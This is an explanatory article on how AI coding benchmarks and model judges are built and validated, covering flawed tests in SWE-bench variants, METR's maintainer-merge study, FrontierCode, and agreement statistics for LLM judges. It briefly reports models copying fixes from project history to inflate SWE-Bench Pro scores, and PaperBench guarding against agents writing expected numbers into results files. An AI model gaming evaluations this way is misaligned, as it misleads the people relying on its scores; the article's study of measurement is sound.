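| Reviewers | Broken tasks | Tasks the best model failed | Broken but passed (minimum) | Broken mainly by low-coverage tests |
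|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 144 | 56 | 30 |
| Engineers | 249 | 144 | 105 | 69 |

Low-coverage tests can't explain all of these passes. Even if the model passed every task with such tests, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other flaws by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. A strict test still accepts any program that happens to match it. A model might choose the name get_annotation because it fits the project's conventions, work out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or have seen the original fix. Many of these passes could be deserved, since the program may do everything the user wanted, but an equally good program with a different function name would fail. The 80.3% therefore contains errors in both directions, and subtracting the broken tasks wouldn't correct it.

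OpenAI's filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal unfair failures than undeserved passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post published on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended Pro, covers 100 tasks picked at random. It lists lenient tests among the most common faults. One task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply one. The post also describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The developers of a program called flipt had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied their tests from before they fixed the mistake.

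### Would a maintainer merge it?

A patch that works still has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the software. In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

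METR mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human ones. METR treated 68% as the best rate to expect from such reviewers and divided the models' merge rates by it, so a merge rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, which is still large.

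The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for example if it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. They used all three reasons for patches that had passed the tests, so the gap includes both incorrect patches and working code that they didn't want. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

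METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. Unlike in a real review, the maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap between test scores and merge rates ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so three projects may not represent the rest. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Merge rates rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

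### Reconciling the two false-fail rates

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues. A valid patch had failed the tests for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited from the same benchmark.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are a common reason for failing. As Wu and colleagues note, a sample chosen this way can't give a rate for the whole benchmark. METR's 31 patches weren't a random sample either, since they came from a pilot and a later check. They also came from only three projects, none of them pylint or SymPy. A count of one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

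Another difference is that OpenAI checked whether a task's tests could reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether they had wrongly rejected a particular patch. Even when a task's tests are flawed, a patch can fail them because it is wrong. METR also counted a failure as false only if a maintainer would have merged the patch, which excluded patches that worked but were badly written.

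False fails make up a growing share of failures as models improve. METR's five models failed about 42% of their tasks, so the flawed tasks that OpenAI identified, 16.4% of the benchmark, could account for at most two-fifths of such failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only 19.1% of the tasks, and the same flawed tasks could account for most of those failures. An assumption that was reasonable for METR's models would therefore be much less reasonable for newer ones.

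### What tests leave out

Ordinary tests would pass a program that is slow on large inputs or unsafe to run. Suppose a model writes a version of merge_ranges that compares every range with every other. It finishes instantly on the three March ranges, but with 100,000 ranges it needs about five billion comparisons, while a version that sorts first needs only one pass through the sorted list. Or suppose the calendar application has to read ranges that a user types, and the model uses Python's eval function, which runs its input as code. The program will read "[[1, 5], [4, 9]]" correctly, but it will also run a command that deletes files if a user types one.

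An evaluator who thinks of these problems can test for slow code with a large input and a time limit, and for security flaws with a malicious input. Readability is harder to test. A program can pass despite having meaningless variable names or repeating code that already exists elsewhere in the application, both of which make it harder to change later.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and released the benchmark on 8 June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped write its 150 tasks, which come from 36 projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's because the model is supposed to infer what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would.

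FrontierCode still runs tests to check that the patch works and doesn't break the rest of the software. It also runs the project's own style checks and limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. If the model has written tests, the grader runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A language model then rates the quality of the code against written criteria. Another language model can adapt the tests to the names the solution uses, so that a working solution doesn't fail just because its names differ from those in the tests.

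The maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

One task in a C++ project is to send every warning through a new function called LOG_WARNING. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The output is the same, so no test of the program's behaviour could detect the difference. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each multi-line warning. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have considered it a minor fault and given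 the patch most of the marks. Such a score measures whether code meets particular people's standards, and METR's 68% baseline suggests that experienced maintainers would reject a good deal of code that others had accepted.

FrontierCode's accuracy is hard to check from outside because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Lu and colleagues use the same figure for two different claims, that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's and that it has 81% fewer misclassifications, which would include false fails, than other leading benchmarks. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the company's coding model with its score on FrontierCode 1.1, a revised version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the scores separately, but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard.

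Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds tasks on security and speed. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements that the instructions don't state but a careful developer would infer. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the user mentions one, a thorough agent fixes both. While checking the new tasks, one of Cognition's agents found a security hole that maintainers had missed in their project's own version of a change.

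Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks from real pull requests, distinguishes code that works from code that also suits the project. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the model Fable 5.1 has a "basic" solve rate of 57.9% and a "tasteful" solve rate of 34.7%.

### Can faulty tests still rank models?

A buyer choosing between two models may not care that both scores are too high, as long as the better model scores higher. METR similarly says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

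The argument holds under a condition that a little algebra makes clear. Let c be the share of tasks for which a model writes a correct program, f the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and g the share of wrong programs that they accept. Then

$$\text{score} = c(1-f) + (1-c)g = g + (1-f-g)\,c$$

The model with the higher c gets the higher score as long as f and g are the same for both models and add up to less than 1. If f is 10% and g is 20%, models that are right 60% and 50% of the time score 62% and 55%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap has shrunk from ten points to seven, so chance is more likely to reverse their order.

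In practice f and g differ between models. In Liu and colleagues' results, 13% of the ChatGPT programs that had passed HumanEval failed the extra tests, compared with only 6% of Phind-CodeLlama's, which was enough to reverse ChatGPT's two-point lead. In Yu and colleagues' results, the first-place agent started 1.4 points ahead of the second but lost 16.6 points, while the second lost 12.0. Unequal errors of this size can reorder the top of a leaderboard, but they would not hide a lead of 20 points.

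Cognition's scores for eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0 of FrontierCode fit this pattern. Version 2.0 has different tasks and stricter grading, and every model scored 9 to 27 points lower on it. Yet 24 of the 28 pairs of models kept their order. The four pairs that switched were within three points of each other on version 1.1. Three of them involved Cognition's own SWE-2, which dropped from third place to sixth.

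Large differences can mislead too if a benchmark favors or disadvantages one model much more than the rest. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's history. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a different benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

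## How a language model is used as a judge

Tests can't grade the explanation of merge_ranges, so an evaluator may have a model judge grade it. The evaluator writes a prompt that sets out what to grade and how. A script then sends the judge this prompt with each output and collects the verdicts.

### What goes into a judging prompt

A judging prompt usually contains the task, the output to grade, the criteria, a scale and a format for the verdict. For the date-range explanation it might look like this, with a script filling in the square brackets each time:

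```
You will grade an explanation of a Python function that merges
overlapping date ranges. Grade the explanation, not the code.

Criterion: does it explain why the function sorts the ranges first?
2 = gives the correct reason
1 = mentions the sorting but gives no reason
0 = gets the sorting wrong or leaves it out

Code: [the function]
Explanation: [the explanation]

First give your reasons in one or two sentences. Then write the
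grade on a new line, in the form "Grade: 2".
```

A judge that correctly follows this prompt avoids the mistakes BLEU made on the same task. The reference sentence and its paraphrase ("It puts the periods in chronological order...") each get 1, because both mention the order without giving a reason. The sentence that says the function sorts by end date gets 0, although BLEU gave it 0.76. To get 2, an explanation would also have to say that, after sorting, a new range can overlap only the last merged range.

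The fixed format lets a script find the grade. The reasons come first because a language model writes its reply from start to finish, so the grade can depend on them.

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had the judge write part of its own prompt. The evaluator supplies the task and the criteria, such as rating the coherence of a news summary from 1 to 5. The judge expands these into steps, such as identifying the article's key points and checking whether the summary covers them in a logical order. The evaluator then adds the steps to the prompt for every summary. Someone should read the steps first, because one set printed in the paper gives the scale as 1 to 10 "where 1 is the lowest and 5 is the highest".

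### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

In early 2023, developers were turning base models, which continue a text, into chatbots by training them on conversations. Users strongly preferred the chatbots, but the two kinds of model scored about the same on standard benchmarks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two evaluations to measure what users liked. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

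Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so the researchers also tried GPT-4 as the judge. Others were already doing this, but nobody had studied it systematically. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and the practice spread quickly.

The same paper suggests that such a judge's scores may partly reflect style. The base model LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and a version trained on about 3,000 conversations scored 5.95. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the base model scored 35.2 and the trained version 37.3. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a few good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Some of the gain was probably real, since answering a question is more useful than rambling on from it, but the model had learned few new facts.

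### One answer, two answers, or a reference

The prompt for the date-range explanation has the judge grade one answer on its own. This takes only one call to the judge per output, and an evaluator can add a new model later without grading the old ones again. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single grades may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than preferences if the evaluator changes the judge. A 7 from one judge is therefore hard to compare with an 8 from another.

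In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits qualities such as clarity, which are easier to recognise than to put on a scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses it with human voters because a large crowd of strangers would not apply the same grading rubric, but each can pick a favourite. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 1,225 for fifty. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing every model with the same opponent. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a test that does this with 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from another version of GPT-4. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether the winning answer is good, so Chatbot Arena has a button for "both are bad".

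Either format works better on factual questions if the judge has something to check the answer against. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys books costing $280 in total. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 got $280 when it solved the problem by itself, but as a judge it wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 makes 295 and declared the second chatbot correct. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 6 when the researchers prompted it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem separately and then put its solution in the judging prompt as a reference answer. The judge in the 500-prompt test also writes its own answer before comparing the other two, according to *JudgeBench* (2024).

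A judge can check an answer against a source text instead of a reference answer. Given a news article, for example, it can check whether a summary is faithful to the article. In the date-range prompt, the source is the code. Without it, the judge couldn't determine whether the function sorts by start date or end date.

A reference answer is useful even if many other answers would be acceptable, as long as the answer being graded doesn't have to match it. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models on German law exams, where students write a long analysis of a case. The judge sees the case, an expert's solution and the solution to grade. It scores ten aspects separately, such as whether the solution spots the legal issues and whether it applies the law to the facts. The scores add up to a total of up to 100 points, and 50 is a pass.

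### From verdicts to scores

The simplest way to turn many grades into one score is to average them. A model's MT-Bench score is the mean of 160 grades, one for each question and one for each follow-up. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) has two judges grade 200 items from 1 to 5, averages the two judges' means and multiplies the result by 20. If the means are 4.1 and 3.7, the score is 78. The lowest grade is 1, so scores range from 20 to 100, and a middling 3 for every item gives 60.

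Whole-number grades lose information. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that judges usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, and that on some tasks one grade, such as 3 out of 5, dominated. Their remedy uses the fact that a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word before it picks one. If the possible grades are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the judge gives grade $s_i$ the probability $p(s_i)$, the score is

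$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose the judge gives one explanation of merge_ranges a 70% chance of a grade of 1 and a 30% chance of a 2, and gives another an 80% chance of a 1 and a 20% chance of a 0. The most likely grade is 1 for both, but their weighted scores are 1.3 and 0.8.

GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues asked for each grade 20 times and used the share of replies that gave each number instead. On news summaries, the method modestly raised one measure of agreement with human ratings, from 0.502 to 0.514, but lowered another, which they attribute to how that measure handles ties. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), where GPT-4o grades from 0 to 100 how far a model's replies respect human values.

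*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probabilities of the grades may not add up to 1, because the judge could write a word instead of a number. If the judge gives a 60% chance to a 1, 30% to a 2 and 10% to words such as "The", the formula gives 1.2. Dividing by 0.9, the total probability of the grades, corrects this to 1.33.

Evaluators convert pairwise verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. A model with 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 75% if ties are left out, or 70% if each counts as half a win. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, explains that a plain average of win rates ignores the strength of the opponents. Chatbot Arena pairs models of similar strength more often because separating them takes more votes, so the best models meet mostly strong opponents and win less often than they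 would against the whole field.

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to allow for this. Each model $m$ has a rating $\xi_m$, and the probability that it beats model $m'$ depends only on the gap between their ratings:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}$$

If one model is rated 1.8 and another 0.8, the exponent is −1, and the first model's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%.

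| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

The ratings are the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the predictions, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's rating at zero. An evaluator can use the ratings to predict results for models that have never been compared. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A's rating is about 2 above C's, and A should beat C in 88% of comparisons. Chatbot Arena originally used Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry ratings because they are better for statistical estimation.

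Ratings put all the models in a single order, but a judge's verdicts don't always fit one. Wang and colleagues found that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It may also call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of the sets of answers they checked contained such a contradiction, mostly because of ties. In 23.3% of pairs, the grades the judge gave each answer separately conflicted with its direct comparison of the two. That figure includes pairs with equal grades where the judge still preferred one answer, which is bound to happen often on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues reduced the first figure to 4.4% and the second to 14.9% by using a finer scale and weighting verdicts by their probabilities.

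### Rubrics written by experts

A single grade for quality mixes several things. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their grade combined accuracy, relevance and creativity, so an accurate but dull answer and a creative but wrong one could both get a 6. Many newer benchmarks of professional work instead use long lists of specific criteria, which experts write for each task.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The agent is given a paper, but not its original code, and has to write code that reproduces the results. An expert may need tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so the researchers worked with one author of each paper, over several weeks, to write a rubric in the form of a tree. The top of the tree is the replication as a whole, and the next level is the paper's main contributions. These are divided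 further until each part is a pass-or-fail criterion that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 such criteria.

To begin grading, the evaluator copies the agent's code to a fresh machine and runs it, so the agent can't simply write the expected numbers into a results file. A judge, the OpenAI model o3-mini, then grades each criterion separately. Its prompt contains the paper, the rubric, the criterion and the ten most relevant files from the submission. Depending on the criterion, the judge assesses whether the code looks correct, whether a certain experiment ran, or whether the results match the paper's.

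Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores of the branches or criteria directly below it. Suppose a contribution has a code branch with a weight of 1 and a results branch with a weight of 2, and the criteria within each branch are equally weighted. If the agent meets 75% of the code criteria and 25% of the results criteria, the contribution scores (0.75 + 2 × 0.25)/3, or 42%. The number of criteria in a branch doesn't affect its weight, so a long list of minor details can't outweigh the main result.

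Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version in which the judge reads the code without anyone running it. Scores for the model o1 on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48), which suggests that having a judge read code is a poor substitute for running it.

To check the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared several models' pass-or-fail labels with their own. They report F1, which combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds. A perfect judge scores 1, and random labels scored 0.49. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83 at about $66 per submission. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830, so they chose o3-mini. Five papers are a small sample, and the researchers have left testing the judge on submissions designed to fool it for future work.

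Other benchmarks use similar rubrics. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task and argues that generic criteria such as "helpfulness" miss what professionals look for. Its judging prompt also includes expert-graded answers as examples of the standard to apply. For the finance benchmark *ICBCBench* (2026), experts draft each rubric, GPT-5.4 makes the criteria clearer and more detailed, and at least three other experts review the result.

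Rubric writers also have to decide whether to allow partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which has 2,593 criteria for research reports, recommends grading each criterion pass or fail. Its judges agreed with people about 20 percentage points more often when grading pass or fail than when there was also a middle grade. But much of that difference may come from having fewer options, because random guesses would match people's labels about 50% of the time with two equally common labels and 33% with three.

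Detailed rubrics take a lot of work to write, and a judge following one can't give credit for a merit that its writers didn't think of. Under the three-point scale, an explanation of merge_ranges would earn no points for an excellent analogy.

### Checklists of facts

If the main concern is whether an answer contains the right information, the rubric can be a list of facts. Researchers who evaluate search systems call these facts nuggets and have used them for two decades, at first with people checking every answer by hand. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, sorts them into facts an answer must have, facts it should have, and errors it should avoid. For the date-range explanation, the list might be:

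- Must have: the function sorts the ranges by start date.
- Must have: it joins a range to the previous one if they overlap.
- Should have: ranges that share only one day also count as overlapping.
- Avoid: the function changes the order of the days within a range.

The judge only has to decide whether each item appears in the explanation and quote the passage where it does. An explanation that includes both essential facts but not the third covers two of three, or 67%. If the evaluator gives each essential fact two points and the other fact one point, the same explanation gets four of five points, or 80%. The evaluator can also subtract points for errors.

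In Dietz's prototype, people choose the facts that the model looks for in answers. An expert reads some answers and highlights important passages, such as one on how the avocado trade has attracted criminal groups in Mexico. The model rewords the highlighted passage as a question that the judge can check other answers against, and the expert sees which passages would match before accepting the question. Dietz doesn't let the model propose facts, because that would bring back circularity, which means grading a system with the same kind of model that produced its output. The paper describes the tool but doesn't test whether its scores are more accurate than those of other judges.

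### Panels and trained judges

An evaluator can also combine the verdicts of several models, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed in 2024. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, so evaluators usually pick models from different companies to make shared mistakes less likely.

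If the verdict had to be unanimous, the same three independent judges would all agree on only 52% of items, but they would be right on 98% of those. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, uses unanimity to choose its criteria. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro apply each draft criterion to sample reports, and the benchmark keeps only the criteria on which all three agree. The researchers first compared the models with three financial analysts on 4,052 items to check that when the models agreed with each other, they usually agreed with experts too. But this filter may remove the criteria that need the most expertise, since judges are likely to disagree about those.

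Other developers train a model to judge, usually by showing it many graded answers. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a recent example and lists earlier ones, including PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus, which grades against a rubric. A small trained judge takes little compute to run, and an evaluator who has a copy can keep using the same version for years, whereas a company may change or withdraw a commercial model. But if another model graded the training examples, the new judge is likely to learn that model's mistakes too. Reward models, which developers use mainly to train other models, are a related kind of judge. They return a number for each answer, typically without reasons.

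### Flexibility, cost and reasons

Model judges are useful because they can apply any criterion that someone can put into words. An evaluator can switch from checking whether a letter is polite to checking whether a summary of a court ruling mentions the dissent by changing only the prompt. Model judges are also cheap compared with expert labour. In PaperBench, for example, judging cost $66 per submission.

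A judge can also give reasons, which help a developer find out what went wrong and help an evaluator spot bad verdicts. When people disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasons. The people considered these reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own verdict in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, but Dietz warns that people who see a machine's verdict tend to go along with it even when it is wrong. A model can also easily produce plausible reasons. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred the first, saying it was more detailed. When the researchers swapped the answers, it preferred the other one for the same reason.

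## Testing whether a model judge is right

To check a judge's verdicts, an evaluator has to compare them with something more trustworthy. For some criteria, that can only be people's opinions. For example, an explanation of merge_ranges is clear if most readers find it clear. Other criteria concern facts, such as whether the function sorts by start date or whether it works. The evaluator can check the second by running the function.

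A model judge can do well on agreement with human readers but badly on correctness, or the reverse. If readers prefer a fluent but false explanation, a judge with the same preference will agree with them but choose the wrong answer.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. But two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

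$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is how often the two raters would match if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person and a judge compare 200 pairs of explanations, with no ties allowed, and each picks the first explanation half the time. By chance they would both pick the first in 25% of pairs and both pick the second in another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. If they agree on 170 pairs, or 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.70.

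Chance agreement is higher when one verdict is much more common. If people accept 180 of 200 explanations, a judge that accepts all 200 agrees with them 90% of the time. But chance agreement, $p_e$, is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

But kappa depends on the share of outputs that are good as well as on the judge. A judge might accept 90% of good explanations and reject 80% of bad ones. If half of the explanations are good, it agrees with people 85% of the time and its kappa is 0.70. If 90% are good, its agreement rises to 89% but its kappa falls to 0.53, although its error rates on good and bad explanations are unchanged. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

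### Preference and correctness

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. The MT-Bench data consist of 2,391 comparisons in which experts either preferred one of two answers or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, with labels showing which one is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

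| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (preference) | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench (chosen or rejected) | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

The judges score almost the same on MT-Bench. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, have kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 there, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Llama predicts which answer people will like about as well as the best models, but is much worse at telling which answer is right. A judge's MT-Bench score is therefore little help in choosing one for factual answers.

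Judges have also become much better at recognising correct answers. In the original JudgeBench paper of 2024, their accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% in the 2026 tests. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so some judges might do better in normal use.

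### A gap that chance doesn't explain

Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 33 to 41 points for every judge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement is 84.9% and kappa is 0.511. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates what judges can do.

They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. But with a $p_e$ of one third, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.77. The two published figures are consistent only if chance agreement is about 0.69. On pairs without ties, the experts and the judge would each have to pick the answer in the same position, such as the first, about 81% of the time. Norman and colleagues, however, describe the labels as balanced.

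More likely, the two figures cover different pairs. Raw agreement leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, and kappa probably includes them. If so, picking a winner in a tied pair lowers a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement. Suppose the experts call 16% of pairs ties and the judge calls none. If the judge agrees with the experts on 84.9% of the other pairs, it agrees with them on 71% of all pairs. Chance agreement is 42%, so kappa is 0.51.

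On the untied pairs alone, with chance agreement of 50%, Gemini's kappa would be 0.70. The correction for chance would then account for only 15 points of the 34-point gap on MT-Bench. The other 19 would arise because the judge rarely calls a tie when people do, which matters little to someone who only wants to know which model is better. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averages about 10 points.

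Some of the JudgeBench figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 96.4% and kappa of 0.84 imply chance agreement of 0.77, whereas guessing between two answers should give about 0.5. But the raw JudgeBench scores vary as widely between judges as the kappas do.

### People as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.5 may mean that the judge is poor, or that people disagree with each other on the question too. To tell which, evaluators have several people label the same outputs.

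In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) had judges decide a fairly clear-cut question, whether models had refused requests for help with scientific misconduct, such as fabricating data. Three people also labelled 1,000 of the replies. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.85 to 0.89, and kappa with the people's consensus was 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, the two judges. Comparison with the consensus gave the judges a slight advantage, because a consensus of three people contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels. But kappa between the judges and individual people still ranged from 0.80 to 0.92.

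Summaries of code are harder to agree on. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had nine people rate 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions from 1 to 5, with three people rating each summary. They compared the median human rating with the ratings of five model judges. GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, did best. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with rating scales and with more than two raters.

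| Question | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse to help? (kappa) | 0.85–0.89 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Does the summary cover the Java function? (alpha) | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Does it cover the Python function? | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Is the Java summary concise? | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Is the Python summary concise? | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Is the Java summary easy to understand? | 0.62 | 0.29 |
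| Is the Python summary easy to understand? | 0.56 | 0.44 |

People agreed closely on whether a summary covers a Java function, so the judge's score of 0.58 is a real shortcoming. The judge scored slightly higher on the Python functions, but it came close to the human figure there mainly because people agreed less with one another.

How well people agree also depends on their instructions. Crupi and colleagues had planned to reuse an older collection of 6,253 ratings by 226 developers, but its alpha for coverage was only about 0.2. No judge could have matched those ratings well, because the raters disagreed with each other. The researchers then wrote guidelines for what each score means, hired their own raters, and got the figures in the table. The new raters scored summaries from newer models, so the guidelines may not explain all of the improvement in agreement.

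Within the same study, model judges can match people on one question and fall short on another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score images, sales job application messages and humorous acronyms that people had made with a chatbot's help. Its scores correlated with people's scores about as well as people's scores correlated with each other. The researchers also had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label each user's messages as collaborative or directive. People's agreement with one another on these labels was moderate, but the model's agreement with them was only fair. On the scale that Crupi and colleagues use, moderate means 0.41 to 0.60 and fair means 0.21 to 0.40.

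Agreement between two model judges can't replace a comparison with people. In the study of misconduct requests, the judges agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.94) more than either agreed with the human consensus. They may have applied the definition of a refusal more consistently than the people did, or they may have made some of the same mistakes.

The people also have to label the outputs without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the titles that models recommend exist in a catalogue. Its labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their labels towards the verdict. Agreement measured this way is likely to be too high.

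### Single outputs and averages

A judge that is unreliable on single outputs can still compare models fairly well, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many outputs. As with faulty tests, the mistakes narrow the gap between two models' scores, but with enough outputs the better model scores higher if the judge's error rates are the same for both.

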